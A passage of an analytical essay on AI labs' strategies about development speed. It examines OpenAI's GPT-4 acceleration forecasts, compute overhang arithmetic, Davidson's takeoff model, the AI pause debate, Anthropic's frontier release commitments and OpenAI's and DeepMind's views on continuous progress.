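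OpenAI did study the problem, however. It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI didn't wait the further six months, which would have put the launch in September 2023, and it gave no reason in the card. On publicity, it wrote that recent releases had shown the limits of a quiet launch when a capability is new and easy to use, presumably referring to ChatGPT, which had started as a quiet launch. GPT-4's launch was not especially quiet. Altman gave an interview to ABC News that week and warned that other developers wouldn't put on some of the safety limits that OpenAI did (Mollman, 2023).

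The forecasts can't show whether OpenAI made the wrong choice, because the card gives only their direction. A six-month delay would have been well worth considering if it slowed the field by four months, but perhaps not if it slowed it by a week. The card also doesn't date the forecasts. If OpenAI consulted the forecasters before ChatGPT came out, they were imagining a much calmer industry than the one GPT-4 entered, in which Bard and Claude were arriving at about the same time. OpenAI called its approach experimental. ChatGPT's first week had just shown that people in an office betting pool at OpenAI could be wrong by a factor of ten about their own launch, although professional-standard forecasters may well do better.

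OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4's main effect in other countries would be to raise demand for competing products. This was plausible, since the Chinese search company Baidu had announced its own chatbot before GPT-4 appeared.

OpenAI did withhold details of how it built GPT-4, including how it constructed the training data, and this could have slowed rivals. Stanford CRFM's transparency assessment, *OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation, which mentions both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Secrecy makes a model harder to copy, but it also protects the business, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI wanted for the field as a whole.

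### Whether the system card fits the essay

Altman published his footnote in favour of short timelines less than three weeks before OpenAI listed faster timelines as a danger in the system card.

The two documents may be compatible, because a company can bring AGI forward in more than one way. Suppose OpenAI discovers a better training method, keeps it secret and reaches AGI a year sooner. It has no more rivals than before, they are no more reckless, and OpenAI has a longer lead that it could use for safety work. Now suppose an impressive product launch brings AGI forward by the same year, because Google rushes its reviews and investors fund a dozen new competitors. AGI arrives on the same date, but an agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach. Someone who wanted AGI soon for the sake of coordination could therefore welcome the secret discovery but fear the launch.

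OpenAI's wording in the card makes this harder to defend, because the company listed faster timelines separately from lower standards and wrote that each raised the risk. Perhaps it meant only faster timelines caused by racing. Or the card may reflect a different view from that of Altman, who had claimed to speak for "many" at OpenAI, not everyone. The second explanation is at least as likely, since companies often publish documents that don't quite agree.

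OpenAI would have struggled to hasten AGI through research alone. Documents that Kahn saw projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million, with computing and data the largest expense. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and over $1 billion for 2024, and it was counting on ChatGPT to attract the customers. It needed products and investors to pay for its research, so it couldn't pursue AGI both quickly and quietly, as a company with a large private fortune might have. The products that impressed investors also alarmed Google.

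### Where the decisions fall on the scale

Anthropic opposed speed when it held back Claude, at least in releases and demonstrations. In training the model, it accepted faster progress so that it could do safety research on a strong model. Nothing in its explanation suggests that it wanted AGI sooner.

The launch of ChatGPT is best treated as evidence neither for nor against OpenAI's support for shorter timelines. OpenAI wanted feedback, and perhaps publicity, and it badly underestimated the reaction. The launch may well have shortened timelines, but OpenAI didn't intend it to.

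The release of GPT-4 is harder to classify. By waiting and consulting forecasters, OpenAI treated acceleration as a drawback, which it wouldn't have done if it simply believed that sooner is safer. But it then turned down a delay that its own forecasters expected to help. OpenAI seems to have accepted the drawback, probably in exchange for revenue and a lead over developers whom Altman trusted less.

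## Whether delay builds up a compute overhang, 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress could jump when the labs resumed training. Altman had given the same argument as one of his reasons for wanting AGI soon. If it fails, only one of the two reasons in his footnote for expecting an early AGI to bring a slow takeoff remains.

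### How a halt could lead to a jump

A lab's largest training run normally grows because chips deliver more computation per dollar, the lab spends more, and researchers find algorithms that do more with the same chips. "Effective compute" combines all three, so a lab that doubles its hardware and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms has four times as much.

Suppose a law freezes the size of the largest training run for two years. Chipmakers have other customers, so they keep improving their chips. An AI lab still has revenue and may keep building data centres to run its existing models. Its researchers can still test ideas on small models. When the law lapses, the lab can use the better chips, extra data centres and new ideas in its next training run.

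The jump comes from whatever keeps growing while training runs are halted, so its size depends on how much the halt covers. If chips and ideas also stood still for twenty years, takeoff would be exactly as fast as before. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Hadshar and Lintz, accordingly counts a moratorium on large training runs as a direct cause of overhang. It also lists advances in computing technology and sudden inflows of capital, either of which could produce a jump without any halt.

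### A two-year halt in numbers

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run normally grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and larger budgets and longer runs account for the rest of the fivefold growth. Now suppose all large training runs stop for two years.

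| What continues during the halt | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Normal progress recovered | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve, but algorithms stall | 2-fold | 3 months | 21 months |
| Chips and algorithms both improve | 18-fold | 13 months | 11 months |
| Algorithms improve, and the lab stockpiles chips at the usual rate | 225-fold | 24 months | none |

If algorithms stall, the lab's old budget buys about twice as much compute as before (1.4 × 1.4). At 15-fold growth a year, labs would ordinarily make that much progress in three months. The halt therefore delays progress by nearly two years, and the jump when it ends is small.

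If researchers keep improving algorithms at the usual rate, they add a factor of nine, and the halt causes a delay of a little under one year. If the lab also keeps adding chips at the usual rate, it catches up completely, so the halt removes two years of gradual progress without causing any delay.

AGI doesn't arrive sooner in any of these cases. The worst outcome is a long wait followed by one large jump in capabilities, which would leave safety researchers without the intermediate models they had hoped to learn from. But the jump is that large only if labs are allowed to stockpile chips, so a halt that also limited chip purchases would make it much smaller.

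The growth rates are round numbers. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, cites estimates that image recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency every 10 to 16 months, and suspects that language models were improving faster. He also cites an estimate that chips double in performance per dollar every two and a half years. With the 10-month figure and the slower chip growth, catching up would take about 3 months if algorithms stalled and 11 months if they kept improving, so the answer doesn't depend much on the exact rates.

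The size of the overhang depends much more on how labs behave during the halt. Researchers can't learn everything from small models, so their algorithms would probably improve more slowly. Labs that couldn't train would also have less reason to buy chips, though they would still want some to serve customers. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's stock of compute grows 2.2 times a year suggests a case between the extremes. If the stock kept growing at that rate, algorithms kept improving, and the lab used the same share of its chips for the next run, it would recover about 17 months of the delay and lose 7.

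The pause proposed in the open letter was much shorter, at six months. If algorithms kept improving and budgets stayed fixed, it would end in a twofold jump, equal to about three months of normal progress, so the net delay would be about three months. That jump seems too small to make takeoff fast, unless the pause came very late.

### Why early AGI could leave more room to grow

Unlike the buildup over time in Altman's argument, the overhang from spending can be larger when AGI comes early. Suppose a lab builds AGI with a $1 billion training run when governments and investors would pay $100 billion for something better. They could soon raise spending a hundredfold, which at the rates above would be worth about 20 months of normal progress, even with no better chips or algorithms. If the first AGI had already cost $100 billion, there would be much less room to increase spending.

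Davidson gives reasons to take the overhang concern seriously. When takeoff lasts less than a year in his scenarios, it is typically because labs rapidly put a larger share of the world's chips into training. AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work might add $10 trillion a year to world output. He put yearly spending at about $20 billion for AI software research and about $100 billion for hardware research, so investors would have strong reason to pay for more.

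However, the share of chips that labs use for training can't rise forever. If AGI arrives late, chips may also be closer to their physical limits by then. Davidson thinks both limits are more likely to slow progress if timelines are long, which supports Forethought's view that a later takeoff would be slower.

A long wait leaves the world with more chips to run AI on. Davidson expects that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models. Developers could make up for the models' weaknesses by having them reason at length, or by having them try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. He thinks this could easily bring AGI forward by five years.

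Waiting allows more chips to accumulate, while rising investment leaves less room to increase spending further. Altman's footnote is right about overhang only if the growth in chips has the larger effect, and he gave no figures for either.

### What Davidson's model implies about timelines

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy estimates the length of takeoff, which is how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. AI counts as able to do a task if a business could profitably hand it over with less than a year's work. In the model, AI improves continuously with effective compute, and Davidson's best guess is that doing every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent of them.

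A 10,000-fold increase takes about 3.4 years at a growth rate of 15-fold a year. Assuming AGI by 2100, Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years and a 25 percent chance that it would last less than one. He expected growth to be faster than it is now, because investors would spend more and AI would do part of the research. In his simulations, that automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

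On a logarithmic scale, the 225-fold leap from a stockpile covers nearly 60 percent of the 10,000-fold gap, the 18-fold jump about 30 percent, and the twofold jump about 7 percent. If a halt with stockpiling ended just as AI reached the 20 percent mark, more than half of takeoff could happen in one training run. The same leap several years earlier would only make a weak model less weak. A halt near the dangerous period therefore needs much tighter control over chips than an earlier one.

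Davidson found that takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to build, because if doing every task isn't very hard, it can't be enormously harder than doing a fifth of them. His central estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 arithmetic operations. Lowering that estimate to 10^31 would raise his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25 percent to 40 percent. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming at least 10^38 operations. AGI that is easier to build would also arrive sooner, so on this evidence an early arrival would be a sign that takeoff may be fast.

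For any given difficulty of AGI, though, slow takeoff and early AGI go together, as Raemon suspected. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. Slow takeoff with early AGI sounds like the combination Altman prefers, but both come from how much harder full automation is than partial automation, which no lab can choose. The result doesn't show what would happen if a lab spent more money to get the same AGI sooner.

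Davidson expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower, which he thought it definitely should.

### A model in which both pausing and spending backfire

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, examines what happens if labs spend more. Its writer had wondered whether early investment might make takeoff more gradual, but concluded the opposite.

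The model adds up three sources of capability: spending, chip efficiency and software efficiency (algorithms and better ways of using models). Each source is limited, and labs gradually use it up. An explosive takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level. The more labs rely on spending to reach that level, the more improvements in chips and algorithms remain. AI systems doing research then find the remaining algorithms very quickly, because they can start work as soon as they exist and don't have to wait for factories.

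More spending also means more AI researchers on the first day. Under the scaling rules in the post, a hundredfold increase in spending pays for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data. The supercomputer that trained it can run ten times as many copies as before.

The writer tested what happens if labs use up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude per year without the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with them. Many of the inputs are arbitrary and the absolute numbers are absurdly high, and the writer asks readers to look only at the relative change.

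If the direction of the result is right, it is a problem for both sides. Either pausing work on algorithms or bringing AGI forward with bigger budgets would make takeoff faster, because more improvements would remain to be made when it began. The safest way to hurry would be to improve algorithms without spending more, which is roughly the opposite of building enormous data centres. On long timelines, early spending would not affect takeoff speed, because labs would have reached their spending limit before takeoff anyway.

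A commenter on the post objected that the spending pool isn't fixed. It is limited by how many of the world's chips a lab could put into one training run, and the supply of AI chips was growing fast enough to double that limit every couple of years. Ramping up spending early gives the pool less time to grow, so the commenter argued that the model underestimates the benefits of doing so. The writer found this interesting and offered to see whether the model could easily include it.

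This objection restores part of Altman's case. It could shrink or reverse the backfire effect, depending on how fast chip production grows and how much the extra copies matter. Another commenter argued that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is controlling it, since a well-coordinated group of developers could go far more slowly than the hardware allowed.

### Overhangs in other technologies

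If halts regularly led to jumps, other technologies should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from 21 detailed case studies and a database of 135 entries. It found no good example of an outside event interrupting a steady trend, followed by rapid growth back towards that trend because some important input had kept improving.

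The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even so, the record didn't quite return to its old trend, and it then stalled again. Few people were spending serious money on very fast cars. If more people had, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

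Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their progress paused because engineers needed three separate changes to work together before the next generation of cables was useful. That pause resembles AGI arriving late because it is hard to build, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a ban.

In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a commenter suggested the growth of the US navy after the pause between the world wars as a possible example of overhang. Someone replied that the other great powers' navies didn't show the same pattern, and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

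AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. In 1974, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them the following year under strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and sends talented people into other fields, and those people take longer to return than investors do. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. AI developers are among the main buyers of graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so manufacturers would probably improve both more slowly during a pause.

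These reasons apply better to a long legal ban than to a short break by one company. Investors who expected OpenAI to resume training in three months would have little reason to sell their shares, and its engineers would have little reason to retrain for other jobs. The lab would also keep buying chips. Progress is therefore more likely to catch up completely after a brief voluntary pause, though the jump would be small because the pause was short.

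The historical search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because few of those technologies were halted from outside while their inputs kept improving. AI may also differ from all of them, since a strong model can help design its successor. AI Impacts still considers overhang plausible enough to worry about, but expects progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate.

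### The argument over pausing

In December 2022, three months before the open letter, Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI should take slowing it down seriously. She lists objections, including several versions of the claim that fast progress is safer. Faster progress might be smoother, or speeding up now might force a slowdown later. Safety work might be best just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case labs should get as close as they can and then stop. Or early safety work might be so useless that delay gains little.

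These claims lead to different policies. Someone who thinks early safety work is useless has no reason to oppose or want a delay. Someone who wants to race to the edge and then stop needs to know where the edge is and have a way to stop. Only the claims about smoother progress and a later slowdown concern overhang.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, applied the overhang argument to algorithms. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He argued that if researchers avoided the technique, people would underestimate existing models for longer, and change would be more abrupt when they discovered their mistake.

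Conjecture replied that removing such an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. For example, prompting a model to reason in steps was known for a few years mainly to a small group around the text game AI Dungeon. Once the technique was public, labs trained models to do it, and the models became much more capable. Publicising it earlier would have reduced the later surprise but would also have given labs a better starting point for the next advance.

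Christiano accepted that the benefit had limits. He thought building GPT-3 in 2010 would probably have left the world better off, because later progress would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond. But he also thought further progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. So although he was one of the best-known advocates of the overhang argument, in 2023 he thought overhang made acceleration less bad than it looked but didn't justify it.

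The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a much stronger case against slowing down that September in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She argued that a pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, push capabilities research underground or abroad, and make a fast takeoff more likely. She treated the years before GPT-3 as a kind of previous pause, because alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to test their ideas on. In her view, their theories from that time did very little good and may have done harm.

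Belrose pointed out that most proposals for a pause did not restrict chip research. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Existing models would also become more useful during the pause, since cheaper computing would let them evaluate more possible answers and check their output. A government could lift the pause gradually, but Belrose expected politics to make the end rapid or haphazard.

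At the growth rates used above, a 16-fold jump equals only about one year of normal progress. A ten-year pause would therefore still have delayed AGI by nine years if algorithms had stalled and budgets hadn't grown. If algorithms had instead kept improving threefold a year, the catch-up would equal about five years of normal progress. Most of that huge and dangerous leap would come from algorithms, so better chips alone are a fairly weak reason to oppose a pause.

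Belrose also assumed that a realistic pause wouldn't cover every country, and that capabilities would keep improving elsewhere, somewhat more slowly. These assumptions strengthen her worry about careless developers abroad. But they weaken the worry about a sudden leap, because labs in the paused countries would partly be catching up with models that people elsewhere were already using.

Readers mostly challenged Belrose on politics. A commenter on a repost of her essay thought the crux was whether other countries would join a pause. The commenter also rejected her view that supporters of a pause bore the burden of proof, arguing that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. In a separate exchange under *AI pause will likely backfire*, someone defended a pause as a stopgap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose replied that calling it a stopgap didn't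 mean the regulation would follow, and asked whether a pause that didn't lead to regulation would be worse than none.

That question is reasonable, but it only supports leaving the pace of development alone, which isn't enough to justify Altman's footnote. Belrose thought a slow takeoff was already the default, because each increase in computing power brings smaller returns than the last. In her view, a lab can get a slow takeoff without hurrying, as long as it doesn't stop.

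### Altman's chip plans

Altman spent part of 2023 seeking money in the Middle East for a chip venture. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising as much as $7 trillion to build more AI chips. He had argued less than a year earlier that a smaller compute overhang would make takeoff slower.

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the two positions contradicted each other. If computing power limits how fast AI can improve during takeoff, a vast supply of new chips removes that limit. It also makes AGI arrive sooner but doesn't help anyone learn how to make it safe. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise close to $7 trillion, but thought a much smaller sum would create the same problem. He asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

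Altman's defenders replied that the danger comes from idle chips. If every new chip goes into AI as it arrives, developers see what each increase in computing power does before they make the next one. One defender imagined a world that ignored AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. Chips that once cost $7 trillion would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody could suddenly train a model far beyond anything people had seen.

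The overhang argument is a good one against ignoring AI for twenty years, but nobody was proposing that. A critic of those defending Altman's chip project asked people to compare two worlds in which OpenAI behaves identically, except that in one of them Altman never pursues more chips. Takeoff looks slower in that world because fewer chips are available when it begins. One defender accepted that the project would speed up takeoff, but thought it would still be gradual enough for people to respond. Another, who had argued that pushing every technology forward made AI safer, conceded that this might have gone too far.

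The timing of Altman's chip plans also fits badly with his argument, which was specifically about short timelines. New chip factories might take about five years to produce anything. If AGI comes later than that, the extra chips could support years of gradual progress beforehand. If it comes sooner, they arrive during takeoff or just after it, when more computing power would speed things up the most.

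Stargate is a harder case. In January 2025, OpenAI and partners including SoftBank and Oracle announced that the venture would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States. Lovely later valued OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion. Spending on data centres mostly goes to chips that manufacturers could already make, so it can use up an overhang. Hadshar and Lintz had suggested that a leading lab might reasonably do this to keep progress continuous, even if it shortened timelines.

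But orders of that size also lead manufacturers to expand, and the data centres will still be there when takeoff begins. A lab that trains the first AGI in those data centres could immediately use them to run a very large number of copies. If the copies were good at AI research, Stargate would have reduced the overhang for training but increased the overhang for running models, and the increase could easily be larger than the reduction.

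OpenAI had a more ordinary reason to want the chips, which was to train its models and serve its customers. The spending probably makes AGI come sooner. It would make takeoff slower only if OpenAI scaled up its training runs in small steps and held back once AI began to speed up AI development. Buying more chips doesn't commit OpenAI to doing either.

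## How the labs' strategies differed on speed, 2023 to 2025

Almost no one repeated Altman's argument for an early AGI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI itself all published longer accounts of their thinking between March 2023 and April 2025, and none of them argued that AGI would be safer if it came sooner. Most leading developers favoured releasing models gradually, and several expected AGI within a few years. But a lab can release each model as soon as it is ready and still wish the whole field were moving more slowly.

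### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* twelve days after Altman's essay. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries rather than years or decades, but it thought it had to prepare for the outcome it expected, not the one it hoped for.

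The company said safety research was a major reason it existed. Some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers, is one of the safety methods that work only on large models. Researchers also need to check whether a method that works on one model still works on a bigger one. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Paying for access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers often have to look inside a model or change how it learns.

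This resembles Hadshar and Lintz's premise that safety work is worth more once models are powerful, but it leads to a different conclusion. It gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with the frontier but no reason to advance it, because Anthropic only needs models close to the best that exist, however good those are. If every lab took twice as long to reach each new level of capability, Anthropic could still study the strongest models and would have twice as long to do so.

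The claim about near-human systems comes closer to supporting early AGI, because if researchers can't study the worst problems until somebody builds such a system, they might want one soon. Anthropic didn't draw that conclusion. It wrote that it must make every effort to keep its safety research from hastening the deployment of dangerous technology.

It is difficult, though, to keep up with other labs without speeding them up. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it doesn't discuss incentives. He expected Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to accelerate, and he wanted to know how the company's actions would affect other labs.

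Cost is probably the main source of that pressure. Anthropic expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. Even if cheaper chips offset part of the increase, a lab that wanted to stay near the frontier would need far more money each year. The obvious way to raise it is to sell a product that competes with OpenAI's, which gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. A company that starts with a research motive can therefore end up behaving much like any other competitor.

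*Core views* also describes when Anthropic would want development to stop. If making advanced AI safe proved impossible, the company would gather evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent such AI from being built. If the problem proved very hard but not impossible, the right response might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it. Anthropic wrote that it should assume it might be in one of these situations until it had good evidence otherwise. But it gave no test for deciding which situation it was in, so it is hard to know what result would have led it to call for a halt.

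Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given another reason for competing, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a safety practice and still succeeds commercially, rivals come under pressure to do the same. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

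The forum post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* argues that Anthropic's place at the frontier has improved OpenAI's alignment research and commitments, but that OpenAI may invest less in alignment than it would with a larger lead. Both could be true, since a company can copy a rival's safety policy and still spend less time testing each model because that rival is close behind.

### Whether Claude 3 broke a promise

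Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024. In its launch post, reprinted in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the company wrote that the largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. It also hypothesized that being at the frontier of AI development "is the most effective way to steer ...". The *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) claimed that the models set new industry benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, coding and other areas.

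This surprised people who thought Anthropic had promised not to do it. Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The writer Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, came away with a similar understanding: Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to release a stronger model before catching up.

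Nobody in these discussions produced a public promise by Anthropic not to advance the state of the art. An Anthropic employee wrote that the strategy had seemed looser than that even before he joined. By his account, the company wanted to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work, but had never ruled out advancing the state of the art. In the replies to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he attributed the confusion to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Another commenter, who had talked to more people about it, offered to bet that he was wrong.

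Amodei's public remarks could support either view. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models much bigger than other organisations', and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. Listeners could easily have taken this as a promise to stay slightly behind. But in a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

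Gwern thought the pitch and the private assurance could both be true. A lab could keep its best model in reserve, and if a newcomer spent $10 billion trying to overtake it, the lab could cut its prices or release the reserved model. Few investors would fund a newcomer facing that threat, so the lab would stay safely ahead without raising the public frontier. Another commenter doubted, with what seems like good reason, that Anthropic had asked for billions of dollars on the understanding that it would never sell a substantially better product than its main competitor.

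People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 was ahead of other models. In its headline comparison, Anthropic mostly used the original GPT-4, which was then a year old. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's November 2023 version, beat Claude 3 Opus on every benchmark where both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer model. A commenter who tried both on 267 word puzzles scored GPT-4 Turbo at 31.0 and Opus at 27.3. Opus seemed stronger on a test of graduate-level science questions.

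Anthropic later told a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. If the commenter reported this correctly, Anthropic had no such policy by mid-2024, but this doesn't establish what Amodei had told people in 2022. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's intention had changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had started a race. That is probably the simplest explanation, and it would mean that Anthropic changed an important part of its strategy without telling some of the people who had relied on it.

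Even if kept, the promise might not have slowed the field much, because "meaningfully" allows small advances. Suppose three labs take turns releasing models, with one release every four months, and each new model is 5 percent better than the best one available. Each lab could honestly say that its own launch was a small advance, but after two years the best public model would be 34 percent better.

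The original post in *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release by arguing that competition would discourage investment. Investors might give OpenAI $30 billion in the hope of monopoly profits if it clearly had the best model, but if three companies had comparable models, investors might give them $10 billion each and expect lower profits in future. The forecast looks poor in hindsight, because OpenAI still signed enormous computing deals in 2025 with Anthropic and Google close behind it, although it might have raised even more without close competitors.

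The Responsible Scaling Policy let Anthropic advance as fast as it liked, provided its safeguards kept up. It limited speed only when a model came close to a danger threshold. When judging whether a model was dangerous, Anthropic would not consider whether rivals had already released equally dangerous ones, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

The policy required a full set of safety tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, did not trigger that requirement, although it solved 64 percent of the problems on one of Anthropic's internal coding tests, compared with 38 percent for Opus. A commenter thought the threshold might be too high if a model could improve so much without reaching it.

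### OpenAI's continuous view of AGI

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI argued that if AGI arrives in one jump, a lab can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they deserve, as OpenAI did when it withheld the language model GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, it wrote, a lab learns how to make the next system safe by putting the current one into use, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

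This argument supports gradual release, and it somewhat weakens the case for an early AGI. In his footnote, Altman favoured short timelines because he thought they would make a slow takeoff more likely. If AI progresses steadily anyway, a lab doesn't need to hurry to make that happen. OpenAI did expect AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, but that was a forecast rather than a reason to hurry. It also hoped for enormous benefits and worried that authoritarian countries might pull ahead of democratic ones. Either could be a reason to want AGI soon, but neither suggests that an early AGI would be easier to control.

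The word "continuous" also doesn't specify how fast progress would be. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), MIRI called OpenAI's message about the pace of AGI development confusing and asked what the company meant by "continuous".

Altman reportedly said in early 2025 that a fast takeoff looked more likely than he had thought a couple of years earlier. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, since a takeoff can be both fast and continuous, but it is harder to reconcile with his footnote. If takeoff is likely to be fast whenever AGI comes, a lab that hurries loses time to prepare and may gain nothing.

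Learning from one model to protect the next also works only if the lessons carry over. The blogger Zvi objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that some changes between models may be large enough to defeat the old precautions or bring threats those precautions weren't designed for. He added that when something is growing exponentially, a company that waits for serious effects before responding will be too late. OpenAI partly conceded the point when it wrote that insights from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for future ones. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet proven that smarter AI could help align superintelligence. MIRI thought OpenAI should take responsibility for proving the assumptions its plan relied on.

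Altman's experience suggests that gradual steps can still surprise the company taking them. *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* records an early 2023 interview in which he preferred gradual releases to dropping a very powerful AGI on the world all at once. OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost three years earlier, and he felt that the step from it to ChatGPT should have been predictable. He wanted to work out why he had misjudged it.

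According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. In The Decoder's account, he argued that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. If he is right, GPT-2 is a poor example of the discontinuous approach. A lab can release models in stages and still wait months between stages.

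OpenAI expected to restrict some releases. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. Any of these would be sensible for a dangerous model, but the public would learn much less from each new model, while OpenAI could still use it internally to build the next one.

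In its 2023 essay, OpenAI also listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could lead it to significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 partly because it feared acceleration. By 2025 it treated deployment mainly as a source of safety. It discussed misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption that year, but didn't mention the effect of its releases on other labs.

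### Google DeepMind's assumptions and Hassabis's preference

Google DeepMind was more precise about continuity. In "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", published in April 2025, its researchers assumed that general capabilities would not make large jumps for a given amount of computing power and research effort. They measured progress against these inputs rather than time, so the assumption could still hold if AI systems began doing AI research, research effort rose very quickly, and capabilities rose with it in a matter of months.

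The researchers were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that someone would build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore concentrated on safety measures that a developer could add quickly to existing training methods. Uncertainty about the date is a good reason to have safeguards ready early, but it doesn't support wanting AGI sooner, and the researchers took no position in the paper on whether AGI should come early.

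Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told TIME in January 2023 that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, and his company would have done more work like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Hassabis's preference for leaving AI in the lab for longer was mainly about when to release it. But chatbots brought in much of the money and competition that sped up research, so a slower release would probably have delayed AGI as well. His account is convenient for Google, which was late to release a chatbot. However, it fits the company's caution before ChatGPT, and he had less to gain from repeating it in 2025, when Google was competing hard.

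### Safe Superintelligence's plan to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the founders called a safe version of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "our entire product road map". Sutskever described the company as a "straight-shot" lab with one goal and one product, according to Quartz, so it would not release a series of chatbots along the way.

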